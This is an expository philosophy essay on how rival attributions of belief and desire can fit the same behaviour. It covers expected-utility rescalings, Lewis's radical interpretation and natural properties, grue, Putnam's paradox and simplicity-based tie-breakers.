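# Natural properties and simplicity as tie-breakers between rival attributions of belief and desire

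## Why the same behaviour fits many attributions of belief and desire

We explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires. An *attribution* is an assignment of beliefs and desires (or values) to a person. It fits well if it matches both what causes the person's inner states and what behaviour those states produce. Very different attributions can account equally well for everything a person does. A *tie-breaker* is a constraint for choosing among attributions that fit equally well. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that some contents are better candidates for belief and desire because they involve natural properties, the properties that mark real similarity between things. Other writers have proposed choosing the simplest attribution.

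### The umbrella

A woman takes an umbrella when she leaves the house. The nuisance of carrying it is 2 units, on whatever scale measures what she cares about. Perhaps she puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and values staying dry in the rain at 10. The umbrella's expected benefit is then 0.3 × 10 = 3, which outweighs the nuisance. But she might just as well put the chance at 0.6 and value staying dry at 5, since 0.6 × 5 is also 3.

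More choices of the same sort don't help us decide between the two accounts. If the umbrella were heavier, so that carrying it had a disutility of 2.9, she would take it on both accounts, and at 3.1 she would leave it at home on both. Her umbrella choices depend only on the product of chance and benefit, and any chance *p* above zero gives the same product, 3, if the benefit is 3/*p*.

A bet seems to offer a way to decide between the attributions, because the prize doesn't depend on how she feels about getting wet. Suppose we offer her a ticket that costs 4 and pays 10 if it rains. If she puts the chance of rain at 0.3, the ticket is worth 3 to her and she should refuse it. At 0.6, it is worth 6 and she should buy it. If she refuses, that seems to rule out the 0.6 attribution.

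That inference holds only if we keep fixed the rule that links her beliefs and desires to her actions. The usual rule is expected utility maximisation, where *utility* is a number for how much a person values an outcome. For each act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the act with the highest total. In its standard form, the rule also assumes that an outcome has the same utility whatever the state of the world, so a prize of 10 is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. The ticket doesn't test whether she follows this rule or whether her utilities stay the same across states.

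### Changing the rule

The 0.6 attribution fits the behaviour again if the worth of an outcome can vary with the weather. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an unsigned draft on the philosopher Edward Elliott's website, gives the general method. Suppose a probability function *p* and a utility function *u* account for all of someone's choices. We can replace *p* with any other probability function *c* that gives nonzero probability to every state that has nonzero probability under *p*, as long as we also multiply the utility of every outcome in each state *s* by *p*(*s*)/*c*(*s*). When we multiply the new utility by the new probability *c*(*s*), *c*(*s*) cancels, so each act keeps the same expected value.

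With the probability of rain at 0.6 instead of 0.3, the multiplier is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 on wet days and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 on dry ones. The value of staying dry in the rain falls from 10 to 5, as in the original 0.6 attribution, but this time the woman refuses the ticket. The prize comes on a wet day, when it is worth only 5 to her, so its expected value is 0.6 × 5 = 3, while the price of 4 still costs her 4 on average (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7).

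Another way to fit the same behaviour is to keep the outcomes the same and add an attitude to risk. In rank-dependent utility theory, a generalisation of expected utility theory, a person may give her chance of the better outcome more or less weight than its probability. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.4, but weights a 0.4 chance of the better outcome at 0.3 and a 0.6 chance at 0.7. She then makes the same choices about umbrellas and tickets as someone who gives rain a probability of 0.3 and has no special attitude to risk.

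Lyle Zynda (2000) pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the preferences which let us describe someone's degrees of belief as probabilities also let us describe her as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. In his example, each probability *p* becomes 9*p* + 1, so impossible events get 1 and certain ones get 10. Rain goes from 0.3 to 3.7 and no rain from 0.7 to 7.3. These add up to 11, although the certain event that it will either rain or not gets 10.

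Under the ordinary rule these numbers give nonsense. An act that brings a utility of 1 whatever happens would score 10 if we treat the day as one case, and 11 if we divide it into wet and dry. So the rule has to change too. For each event *E* on which an act has a constant outcome, multiply that outcome's utility by the new degree of belief and then subtract the utility once. The total is

Σ [(9*p*(*E*) + 1) × *u*(*E*) − *u*(*E*)] = 9 × Σ *p*(*E*) × *u*(*E*).

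This is nine times the ordinary expected utility. Multiplying every option's score by nine doesn't change which option scores highest, so every choice stays the same.

The scores for the woman's two decisions, with 0 for leaving the umbrella or declining the ticket, are as follows.

| Attribution | Taking the umbrella | Buying the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Rain 0.3, dryness worth 10, ordinary rule | +1 | −1 |
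| Rain 0.6, dryness worth 5, ordinary rule | +1 | +2 |
| Rain 0.6, values vary with the weather | +1 | −1 |
| Rain 0.4, with an attitude to risk | +1 | −1 |
| Rain 3.7 on Zynda's scale, with his rule | +9 | −9 |

Only the 0.6 attribution under the ordinary rule has her buying the ticket.

Rival attributions that fit the same choices are a problem for realists, who take beliefs and desires to be psychological states that help to cause those choices. Someone who thinks that probabilities and utilities just summarise an agent's choices has no reason to care about the differences, since all the summaries that match the choices are equally good. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls this second view constructivism.

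A realist can object, as the draft does, that 9*p* + 1 is only a change of notation. We normally assign numbers to lengths so that the length of a whole is the sum of the lengths of its parts. We could instead make it the product and rewrite the law for how far a spring stretches to suit, and the spring would behave as before. Likewise, a person with a belief of 3.7 and Zynda's rule may simply be the person with a belief of 0.3 and the ordinary rule, described with different numbers. The draft's test for this is roughly whether each component of one theory translates value by value into its counterpart in the other, independently of the remaining components, with all preferences preserved. Zynda's scale passes, but utilities that vary with the weather fail because a prize of 10 would have to translate into both 5 and 17.5. The attitude to risk also fails on the standard interpretation, which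 treats it as a separate part of the woman's psychology.

The objection seems right, so Zynda's numbers alone don't establish that two different minds can make all the same choices, but the weather-dependent attribution does. Zynda had suggested that all the workable ways of assigning degrees of belief share an ordering of events from less to more likely. The two attributions here don't share even that. The woman thinks rain less likely than not on one and more likely than not on the other, and she would make the same bets and the same choices about carrying an umbrella on both.

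### Lewis and the case of Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked what could narrow down the possible attributions of belief and desire. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and what would have happened had things gone differently. At the start, we know nothing about his mind or language. The task is to work out from the physical facts what Karl believes and desires, and what his words mean.

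Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter to ask "how do the facts determine these facts?", not to advise anyone trying to understand a stranger. He assumed that the physical facts determine what Karl believes and wants, to the extent that anything does. On this assumption, two Karls who were physically alike in every respect could not differ in their beliefs or desires.

For Lewis, the constraints on an answer come from the common-sense theory of persons, the platitudes about belief, desire and action that everybody more or less knows. He listed six principles, of which four are about Karl's language and how he expresses himself in it, and two bear directly on attributions of belief and desire.

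The Rationalisation Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to spell this out with decision theory. Given the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl, what he does at a given time should have at least as high an expected utility as anything else he could do then. "Behaviour" here means only bodily movement, such as Karl's fingers tracing a certain path. Signing a cheque does not count, because signing already involves an intention.

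The Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to by our own standards, since we have no others. Lewis did not want this to turn Karl into a copy of the interpreter, so if Karl's evidence was misleading, we should attribute to him the errors we would have made in his place. Lewis therefore suggested a more careful version, in which some common method of learning from experience should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Likewise, some common set of basic values should yield roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his. The match is only rough because training changes people, and Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

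Rationalisation stops us from freely changing the rule that leads from belief and desire to action. Lewis regarded decision theory, minus its frills, as the core of the common-sense theory of persons. If he was right, that rule is part of what makes a state a belief or a desire. But both original attributions still satisfy Rationalisation as far as taking the umbrella goes, and the weather-dependent one appears to as well. For the details, Lewis pointed to Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which assigns utility to whole propositions about how things are. "I win the prize and it is raining" can have a different utility from "I win the prize and it is dry".

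We must therefore rely mostly on Charity to choose between the attributions. If the woman had heard a forecast that gave rain a 30 per cent chance, and we would have trusted it in her place, Charity supports attributing to her a credence of 0.3 in rain. It also counts against saying that everything matters to her 3.5 times as much on dry days (1.75 compared with 0.5), since hardly anyone cares about things in that way. Most people would probably reach the same verdict. But it depends on our knowing her evidence and on her values being close enough to ours for the comparison to be fair.

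Elliott (2023) reports in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis's 1974 paper contains a conjecture that at most one attribution could satisfy both principles perfectly. Lewis offered no proof, and added that if the conjecture turned out false, that would only show that his list of constraints was incomplete. Where no attribution is perfect, the correct ones are those that strike the best compromise, and there will probably be several.

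Lewis later thought that he had tied Karl's mind too closely to Karl's own behaviour. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) illustrates the problem with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. Suppose that in this model a certain hardware state is the state of having a particular ten-digit number in register 17, but in one defective calculator the same state does something different. We would still say that the defective calculator has the number in its register, because that is what the state is in calculators of that model. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that plays the part of a desire for fame in most human beings, even if nothing he does suggests it. So we need an attribution for Karl's kind as a whole before we have one for Karl, and even a complete account of his own behaviour may support the wrong attribution.

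In 1983 he also replaced the two principles with principles of fit and principles of humanity. The principles of humanity are presumptions about what a person can reasonably believe and want.

### Policies, planners and rewards

The 1974 principles have another gap, which concerns behaviour. As Elliott reads them, Charity covers only the evidence Karl has actually had, and Rationalisation covers only what he actually does. But Karl might be afraid of clowns even if he never meets one. What he would do if he saw a red nose and silly shoes is part of what makes it true that he has this fear, and a record of his actual movements leaves it out.

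A *policy* is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation, including situations that never arise. Researchers who treat the problem mathematically often start with a policy and ask what produces it. One approach splits the explanation into a *reward*, which measures how good each act is for the agent in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns that reward into the policy and accounts for any mistakes the agent makes.

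Suppose a man walks out into a downpour without his umbrella. His reward may rank being dry above being wet while his planner sometimes forgets things, or his reward may rank being wet above being dry while his planner makes no mistakes. Both pairs produce the same behaviour. A planner and a reward that together yield the observed policy are a *split* of that policy, and the *intended split* is the one human judges would accept as separating what the man values from his mistakes. Some splits are degenerate, meaning they yield the policy trivially, for example by treating every act as exactly what the agent wanted.

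In this scheme, beliefs are part of the planner. We can split the woman's policy into a planner that acts on a 0.3 chance of rain and a reward that gives each outcome a constant value, or into a planner that acts on a 0.6 chance and a reward that varies with the weather. Knowing her whole policy doesn't help us choose between these splits, because both produce the same choice in every decision she could face.

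Preferring the simpler split between belief and desire requires a measure of simplicity. The standard one is *description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in a given programming language. A one-line loop can print a million zeros, so they have a very short description. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

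"0.3 and 10" and "0.6 and 5" score almost the same on this measure, because they differ only in a couple of numerals. Values that vary with the weather would usually take a longer program, because it has to contain a multiplier for each kind of day. Zynda's version needs an extra subtraction in the decision rule. But these comparisons depend on the programming language. In a language with Zynda's scale and rule built in, the ordinary probabilities would need the extra code.

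### Evidence about the fact, or part of the fact

A tie-breaker between attributions can serve as evidence. On this *evidential* reading, something has already settled what a person believes and wants, and the tie-breaker helps us guess what that is. An astronomer uses simplicity this way when two orbits fit her observations of a planet and she prefers the simpler one. The planet's path doesn't depend on her preference, so she is right to prefer the simpler orbit only if simpler orbits tend to be the true ones.

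For Lewis, by contrast, an interpretive scheme assigns attitudes to people on the basis of their physical states, and the scheme that best meets his constraints is "ipso facto correct". To desire fame is to be someone to whom the best scheme for your kind assigns that desire. On this *constitutive* reading, the tie-breaker is part of what makes an attribution correct, so there is no further fact about the person's attitudes against which to check it.

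If tie-breakers are evidence, an unbroken tie means that we don't know which attribution is true. For Lewis, it means that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that the best schemes conflict. He thought we could then credit Karl with only what the tied schemes agree on or, "more daringly", with everything that any of them assigns. On his view, if nothing favoured 0.3 over 0.6 for the woman with the umbrella, she would have no definite degree of belief in rain for us to discover.

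Whether a tie-breaker can be treated as evidence also depends on who is interpreting. Lewis's interpreter has all the physical facts, and by hypothesis nothing beyond those facts and the constraints settles what Karl believes, so there is no further fact for a tie-breaker to be evidence of. The evidential reading suits ordinary observers, who see some of what Karl does and little of how he works inside.

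Simplicity therefore needs a different defence on each reading. Defending it as evidence requires showing that the true attribution tends to be simple. Perhaps brains have limited room and store simple sets of values more easily, or perhaps simple attributions have a good record of predicting what people do next. These are empirical claims that could turn out to be true to some degree. But a record of prediction can't decide between two attributions that agree on the whole policy, because no future behaviour will favour one over the other. The support then has to come from somewhere else, such as the study of the brain.

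To defend simplicity as part of what makes an attribution correct, one has to show that the constraint belongs to our notions of belief and desire; its reliability is irrelevant. Lewis held that the constraints must come from common sense, or from a systematic statement of it, and that scientific findings that go beyond common sense must be excluded "on pain of changing the subject". He argued that decision theory meets this standard despite looking unfamiliar, but it is much less obvious that program length does. One of his six principles, the Principle of Generativity, does include a demand for simplicity, but it applies to the rules that assign truth conditions to the sentences of Karl's language, not to what Karl believes or wants. Common sense does seem to include some preference for simple desires, since we hesitate to credit anyone with a wish full of arbitrary exceptions. But we also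 readily say that the man in the rain forgot his umbrella, which adds a lapse of memory when a taste for getting wet would have explained his behaviour.

Karl need not believe in the constraint or have heard of it. Hilary Putnam had argued against such constraints on interpreting language, because any constraint a philosopher proposes is just more theory, whose words also need interpreting. Lewis answered that a correct interpretation must conform to the constraint itself, not merely make the philosopher's statement of it true. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, finds the reply "wholly persuasive", though he doubts other parts of Lewis's account. Anyone who thinks that simplicity partly determines what people want can give the same answer.

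Suppose that, on the simplest attribution that fits the man's policy, he wanted to get soaked, but everyone who knows him would say he forgot. If simplicity is evidence that an attribution is correct, the evidence is misleading in his case, but simplicity may still be a fair guide to most people. Someone who thinks simplicity is part of what makes attributions correct must say that the man did want to get soaked or that some other constraint outweighs simplicity in his case, or else concede that simplicity was never a constraint on desire.

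The choice of programming language also matters more on the constitutive reading. If simplicity makes attributions correct, two languages could give different answers about what the man wanted, and we would need some reason to count one of them as the right language for describing minds. If simplicity is only evidence, choosing a language amounts to guessing which kinds of mind are common, and that guess can be debated like any other.

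## 1983 to 1994: Lewis limits what can be believed or wanted

Lewis held that we should attribute to someone a belief about green things rather than a belief about some arbitrary collection of things, unless something counts against doing so. He explained what makes a collection arbitrary by distinguishing natural from unnatural properties, a distinction he also used to explain resemblance, laws of nature and causation.

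### Natural properties and grue

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) treated a property as a class of things. To be a donkey is to belong to the class of all donkeys, possible as well as actual. Every class counts as a property, however odd, so your left shoe and the planet Neptune share a property that nothing else has.

If every class of things counts as a property, we can't explain resemblance by saying that similar things share more properties. Suppose a world contains only two pennies, a pencil and a cloud. These four things form 2⁴ = 16 classes, including the empty one. The two pennies are both in four of these classes, because the pencil and the cloud can each be in or out. But a penny and the cloud are also both in exactly four, so by this count the pennies are no more alike than a penny and the cloud.

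Lewis's remedy was to count only a small minority of properties as natural. Two things that share a natural property resemble each other in that respect, and a thing's natural properties affect what it can cause. The most natural are the *perfectly natural* properties, which together would be enough to describe the whole world. Lewis left it to physics to find them, and thought that mass and charge were probably among them. He took the idea from D. M. Armstrong, who believed that there are relatively few universals, each wholly present in everything that has it. But Lewis thought we could do without universals if we took naturalness or resemblance as basic.

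The standard example of an unnatural property comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time, say the start of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, but an emerald first observed in 2101 will be grue only if it is blue. Two grue emeralds can therefore differ in colour.

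Most properties that we talk about are neither perfectly natural nor completely arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis proposed that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. For example, if being charged and being next to something are both perfectly natural, then being next to something charged is more natural than being next to an uncharged thing that is next to something charged.

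Lewis's rule allows definitions to use only words for perfectly natural properties and some logical vocabulary. Without such a rule, the length of a definition would depend on which words were taken as basic. A thing is *bleen* if it is blue and someone observes it before 2100, or green and nobody does. Someone who took "grue" and "bleen" as basic could define green as "grue and observed before 2100, or bleen and not observed before then", and green would then have a longer definition than grue. Description length depends on the programming language in a similar way, but here physics is supposed to supply most of the language. The choice of logical vocabulary could still affect the lengths.

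The philosopher Theodore Sider raised a more serious worry in 1995. Properties like green and grue may have only infinitely long definitions in terms of perfectly natural ones, in which case the rule would count them as equally natural. Lewis also suggests in his 1983 paper that a property like being metallic owes its naturalness to a close-knit family of more basic properties, and every metallic thing has at least one of them. But this idea gives no way to compare two such families. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, it is an entirely open question whether ranking properties by their definitions succeeds. Lewis's arguments about thought depend more on comparisons, such as green being more natural than grue, than on an exact measure of naturalness. The arguments would fail if, as some philosophers hold, such comparisons reflect only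 our own interests.

### Putnam's argument about reference

Lewis used natural properties to answer an argument of Hilary Putnam's about what words refer to. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) introduced the argument with a familiar way of giving a name a referent. A detective announces that Jack the Ripper did certain things, and the name then refers to whoever did them. This works because the detective's other words already refer to something. If we tried to introduce our entire vocabulary this way, our words would refer to whatever makes our total theory of the world true, and nothing else would constrain what they refer to.

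A theory can come true far too easily on those terms. Take a theory on which there is exactly one cat and exactly one mat, the cat is not the mat, the cat is on the mat, and nothing else is on anything. In a world that contains only a spoon, a bucket and a cloud, let "cat" refer to the spoon, "mat" to the bucket, and "on" to a relation that only the spoon bears, and only to the bucket. The theory is then true. "Cat" could refer to any of the three things and "mat" to either of the other two, so six assignments work. In a world of a million things, about a trillion would.

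The same method works for any consistent theory. Such a theory is true of some structure, perhaps an imaginary one. We pair each thing in that structure with its own partner in the actual world, and let each word refer to the partners of whatever it referred to in the structure. The world only has to contain at least as many things as the structure does.

Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory, one that passes every test we could give it, might still be false. Lewis warned that he had restated the argument freely and might have misunderstood Putnam. As he understood it, the argument doesn't depend on the theory being ideal, so it would also show that any consistent theory is true of any large enough world. Lewis thought this incredible, and inferred that something besides our theory must constrain what our words refer to.

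Lewis placed the constraint on the referents, following a suggestion that the philosopher G. H. Merrill had offered to realists, though he was not one himself. On this view, our words can refer only to eligible things and classes, those whose boundaries follow real similarities and differences. Many philosophers would look for the constraint in the causal links between words and things instead. Lewis didn't, because he thought that speakers usually include those links in their descriptions, as when someone uses "beech" for whichever trees gave rise to her use of the word. The causal link is then part of her theory, and we can reinterpret it along with everything else.

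This constraint does little for my theory of one cat and one mat, since a spoon is also a fairly eligible referent. It matters more when a theory covers millions of cats and much about how they live. If we make such a theory true by pairing things off at random, "cat" will refer to some jumble of spoons, clouds and halves of bridges. The constraint also applies to individual things. Lewis contrasted Bruce, a cat, with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Matter changes abruptly in density and chemical make-up at Bruce's edges, but not at the chunk's. If referents must be eligible, a consistent theory may have no acceptable assignment that makes it true, so we can again be wrong about the world.

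Merrill had treated eligibility as all or nothing, but Lewis made it a matter of degree. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. The class of grue things is less eligible still, but far more eligible than most classes. The correct assignments of referents are those that best balance the eligibility of the referents with the truth of our total theory.

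The balance explains why our oldest words don't refer to the properties of quarks. If "cat" referred to electrons, its referent would be highly eligible, but almost everything we say about cats would be false. The class of cats is therefore a better referent overall, despite its long definition. The balance also explains how we can talk about grue. Blueness would be a more eligible referent for "grue", but it would make our definition of the word false.

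Lewis did not say exactly how to weigh eligibility against truth. He accepted that some indeterminacy would remain, as long as the wildest assignments were excluded. He thought, for example, that undetached rabbit parts were only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

### The same problem for thought

In *Putnam's Paradox* Lewis discussed language on Putnam's terms, but he would rather have started with beliefs and desires and used them to explain what words mean. He argued in the last section of *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that starting there wouldn't get rid of the problem.

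Here we start with the states a person can be in, and the causes and effects of each, and have to assign contents to those states. The *principles of fit* require the contents to match the causes and effects. A state we interpret as an intention to raise one's hand should typically make the hand go up. A state we interpret as a set of beliefs and desires that makes raising one's hand a good idea should typically cause that intention. A visual experience of something round should typically come from round things in front of the eyes, and should lead the person to believe that something round is there.

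These principles allow some absurd attributions, because a mistake about what someone believes can offset a mistake about what she wants. Lewis showed this with a deliberately simple model, whose two parts Elliott writes as *P* and *U*. *P* assigns a probability to every possible world (a complete way for things to be) and represents how she is disposed to form beliefs before she has any evidence. *U* represents her basic values by assigning each world a number for how desirable it is to her. When she receives evidence *E*, she updates by conditionalising, which means that she gives probability zero to the worlds that *E* rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion so that they again add up to 1.

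How much she wants to do an act *b* after evidence *E* is then her average utility over the worlds in which she gets that evidence and does that act, weighted by probability:

*D*(*b*) = Σ *P*(*w*)*U*(*w*) / Σ *P*(*w*).

Both sums run over the worlds *w* in which she receives *E* and does *b*. *P* and *U* fit her if any evidence she might receive would put her in a state that causes an act whose *D* is at least as high as that of any alternative.

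Call two worlds *equivalent* if she has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. *E* and *b* concern only her evidence and behaviour, so if one of two equivalent worlds appears in the sums, the other does too. *D* therefore depends only on two totals for each group of equivalent worlds: the sum of *P*(*w*) and the sum of *P*(*w*)*U*(*w*). We can move probability and utility around within a group without changing any of her choices, as long as both totals stay the same.

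Suppose a woman with a pot of soup on the stove is deciding whether to leave it or stay and watch. If she leaves, the soup remains soup in one possible world. In another, it turns into a kangaroo as soon as nobody is observing it, and back into soup before anyone returns, without leaving a trace. Her evidence and behavior would be the same in both worlds. Suppose she assigns the ordinary world a probability of 0.9 and the kangaroo world 0.1, given that she leaves, with utilities of 10 and 0. The expected utility of leaving is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so she leaves if watching the pot has a utility of 5.

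Lewis swaps the two worlds, giving each the other's probability and utility. The woman now thinks it 0.9 likely that her soup will turn into a kangaroo, and hopes it will. The expected utility of leaving is still 9 (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10). We can also change the numbers without making an exact swap.

| Attribution | Probabilities (ordinary, kangaroo) | Utilities (ordinary, kangaroo) | Total probability | Total of probability × utility |
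|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beliefs and desires | 0.9, 0.1 | 10, 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Both swapped | 0.1, 0.9 | 0, 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Ordinary beliefs, odd desires | 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 90 | 1 | 9 |
| Odd beliefs, ordinary preference | 0.1, 0.9 | 90, 0 | 1 | 9 |

She leaves the kitchen on all four attributions. More evidence can't help us choose between them, because equivalent worlds are alike in all the evidence she ever gets. The transitions between her states don't help either. Elliott stresses that fit concerns these transitions as well as behaviour, so when evidence takes a person from one state to another, the beliefs we assign to the later state must be the earlier ones updated on that evidence. The swapped beliefs meet this requirement as well as the ordinary ones do, because evidence that leaves both soup worlds open scales their probabilities by the same factor. The principle about visual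 experience makes no difference, since she sees soup whenever she looks.

Lewis's swap doesn't change the probability of rain for the woman with the umbrella, because a wet day and a dry one give her different evidence and so don't belong to equivalent worlds. To change that probability from 0.3 to 0.6, we had to let the value of everything vary with the weather. The soup attributions, by contrast, differ over something she will never observe.

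Lewis called the model's simplifications "dire". Among other things, it leaves out intentions, changes in basic values and the limits of people's logical abilities. It also treats belief and desire as attitudes to whole worlds, though he thought they often concern one's own place in the world. He proved the result only for this simple model, but conjectured that we could still turn reasonable attributions into perverse ones with these factors included. That seems likely in the soup case, since the missing factors could rule out the perverse attribution only by treating the two worlds differently, even though everything seems the same to her in both.

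### Principles of humanity

Lewis answered by adding the *principles of humanity*, which favour attributions that give a person the beliefs and desires we would consider reasonable for someone who has lived her life. Like the more careful version of his Principle of Charity, they allow for misleading evidence and apply to her basic values and ways of learning as well as her current attitudes.

Lewis used natural properties to justify presuming that a person expects emeralds to be green rather than grue. We should likewise presume that she wants a long life, rather than a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case a life that lasts an even number of weeks. If she knows she was born on a Tuesday, either desire would lead her to act in the same way, so her behaviour gives us little reason to prefer one to the other. The second desire is a worse candidate because its content is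 much less natural. Lewis added that the principles of humanity would also support presumptions that aren't about naturalness.

Elliott compares the extra principles to the choice of a unit and a zero point for temperature. Relations between temperatures fit both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and relations between mental states fit more than one assignment of contents, so in both cases we need something further to fix the numbers or contents. The comparison shows why fit alone doesn't settle the contents, but it could make the remaining choice seem to matter less than it does. Switching to Fahrenheit doesn't make a room warmer, but a woman who expects a kangaroo in her kitchen seems to have a different mind from one who expects soup.

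Lewis also applied the presumption to a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke had found in Wittgenstein. *Quaddition* gives the same results as addition unless either number is above some limit, say 1,000, in which case it gives 5. A schoolgirl who has never worked with numbers that large has given the same answers as someone who quadds would give. The puzzle is why we say that she intends to add rather than quadd. Her dispositions may not help, because if she met a large number, she might give up and complain that the problem was too hard.

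The naive reply is that adding, unlike quadding, means carrying on in the same way when the numbers get bigger. Lewis thought this reply correct, provided that we can say what carrying on in the same way is, and he used natural properties to do so. Instances of adding are alike in a way that instances of quadding aren't, and quadding is "worse by a disjunction". So if nothing else favors either interpretation, she intends to add.

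The presumption can be overridden. Someone might decide to take up quaddition tomorrow to tease philosophers, and explicitly tell herself so. Her thoughts and behaviour would then be hard to fit to an intention to add, so we would attribute the less eligible intention to her. Similarly, the word "grue" can have an unnatural referent if we make a special effort to give it one.

Lewis regarded constraints of this kind as part of what makes an attribution correct. He compared the contents of thought to laws of nature, which on his account are the regularities that belong to the best overall system for describing the world. Simplicity helps to make a system the best one, so it is no coincidence that laws are fairly simple. In the same way, if naturalness helps to make an attribution the best one, it is no coincidence that the contents of our thoughts are fairly natural. Lewis therefore rejected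 the idea that psychologists might discover that people mostly think about natural properties, because we cannot first work out what people think about and then check how natural it is. He also rejected the reverse idea that properties are natural because we think about them.

His main argument for this is that we would have no idea how to interpret anyone if all properties were equally eligible. But the soup argument shows only that fit isn't enough, not that we must add naturalness. A ban on unreasonable beliefs and values might exclude the kangaroo without a separate test of how natural its content is. Later readers disagree about which of the two Lewis was relying on. He had already argued that we need natural properties to distinguish genuine causes from spurious ones, so on his view a causal theory of content would rely on them too.

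### Three limits

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) again traced these constraints to the common-sense theory of persons, which he now called *folk psychology*. He compared our knowledge of it to our knowledge of grammar, because we can tell whether a particular explanation of someone's behaviour makes sense but can't state the principles we use to tell.

Everybody knows that people overlook options, make bad inferences and keep their beliefs in separate compartments, so Lewis took folk psychology to be a theory of "imperfect, near-enough rationality". It can allow for a man who forgets his umbrella, whereas the simple model allows him to do only what ranks highest given his beliefs and desires. Because folk psychology applies primarily to inner states and what they typically cause, it can also allow for someone who hides his attitudes all his life or who is completely paralysed. But if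 a case is strange enough, it no longer makes sense to call the states beliefs and desires.

Lewis also argued that some fairly short recipe must pick out mental states from physical ones, even if it is hard to find. He imagined a grid of a million dots, each light or dark. It can show 2^1,000,000 different pictures, and since any class of pictures counts as a property, those pictures have 2^(2^1,000,000) properties between them. Nearly all of these are far too complicated for anyone to notice or name, and the physical world has vastly more. Yet we manage to keep track of what people believe and want, which we couldn't do if mental states were as complicated as most of those properties. A short recipe can still assign complicated beliefs and desires to a complicated brain, just as a short formula produces the endlessly intricate Mandelbrot set.

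The 1994 paper sets three limits on what the recipe may assign. One applies to basic desires, which are desires for things a person wants for their own sake. Tastes differ, but some basic desires, such as a craving for a saucer of mud, would be unintelligible.

Lewis also limits which hypotheses a person can find plausible before she has any evidence. Suppose she starts out thinking it 1,000 times as likely that all emeralds are green as that all emeralds are grue. Both hypotheses predict that every emerald she examines before 2100 will be green, so each green emerald supports them equally and the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1. If she had started out favouring grue by 1,000 to 1, that ratio would have stayed the same too, and she would now confidently expect blue emeralds in 2101. Evidence can't correct this bias before 2100, so any objection to attributing it to her has to apply to her starting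 point.

The remaining limit applies to any content, whether a person believes it, doubts it or wants it to be true. Contents may be far from the perfectly natural properties, but not too far, and badly gerrymandered ones are presumed to be ruled out. This presumption can be overridden, since people can think about gerrymandered properties such as grue.

In the soup example, attributing odd desires to the woman, so that her greatest hope is for an unobserved kangaroo, conflicts with the limit on basic desires. Attributing odd beliefs to her conflicts with the limit on prior plausibility, because nothing she has seen could have led her from an ordinary starting point to a probability of 0.9. The swapped attribution conflicts with both limits. The limit on gerrymandered contents may also count against it, since being soup when observed and a kangaroo otherwise is much like being grue. But this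 content can't be completely ineligible, because the ordinary attribution also includes it, with a probability of 0.1.

The limits help less when each attribution breaks a different one. Suppose the woman with the umbrella has heard a forecast of a 60 per cent chance of rain, and she takes her umbrella but refuses the ticket that pays out if it rains. She may have always been inclined to halve forecasters' probabilities, in which case she puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and values things in the ordinary way. Or she may trust the forecast, and everything matters to her 3.5 times as much on dry days. The first attribution gives her a strange way of forming beliefs and the second gives her strange values. Lewis never said how to weigh one kind of strangeness against the other. Most of us would probably say that she distrusts forecasts, but if common sense has no settled view, then on his account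 there is no fact about how likely she thinks it is to rain.

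## 2005 to 2022: When the simplest interpretation of a language is the wrong one

Lewis had compared the contents of thought to laws of nature, which he thought belong to whichever system best combines simplicity with information about the world. But we can't say which of two systems is simpler until we fix the vocabulary they must use.

### A complete theory in three words

Suppose that a complete physics of our world would fill a library. Someone introduces a new predicate, *F*, which applies to everything in our world and to nothing in any other possible world. The sentence "everything is *F*" is then true only in our world, so it rules out as much as any theory could. If we accept it as a theory, it is better than the complete physics, because it is at least as strong and only three words long.

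Lewis used an example of this kind in 1983. The philosopher Robert Williams notes in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2007) that it works only if we measure the information in a theory by what must be true if the theory is true. "Everything is *F*" couldn't be true if copper didn't conduct electricity, but nobody could use the sentence to prove that copper does.

To fix this, Lewis required each theory's basic predicates to stand for perfectly natural properties. *F* doesn't stand for one, so we have to replace it with its definition before we measure the theory, which would then be long enough to fill the library again.

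Williams showed that the same remedy leads to Lewis's preference for natural referents. He treats a theory of meaning as a list of clauses, one for each word, such as "'cat' applies to a thing if and only if it is a cat". We measure the theory's simplicity by rewriting what comes after "if and only if" in the vocabulary of physics and adding up the lengths of the clauses. The clause for "cat" is then about as long as the physical definition of being a cat, and Lewis uses the length of that definition to measure how unnatural the property is. The shortest theory is therefore also the one whose referents are the most natural overall. So anyone who believes that words mean what the simplest fitting theory assigns to them doesn't need a separate rule about eligibility.

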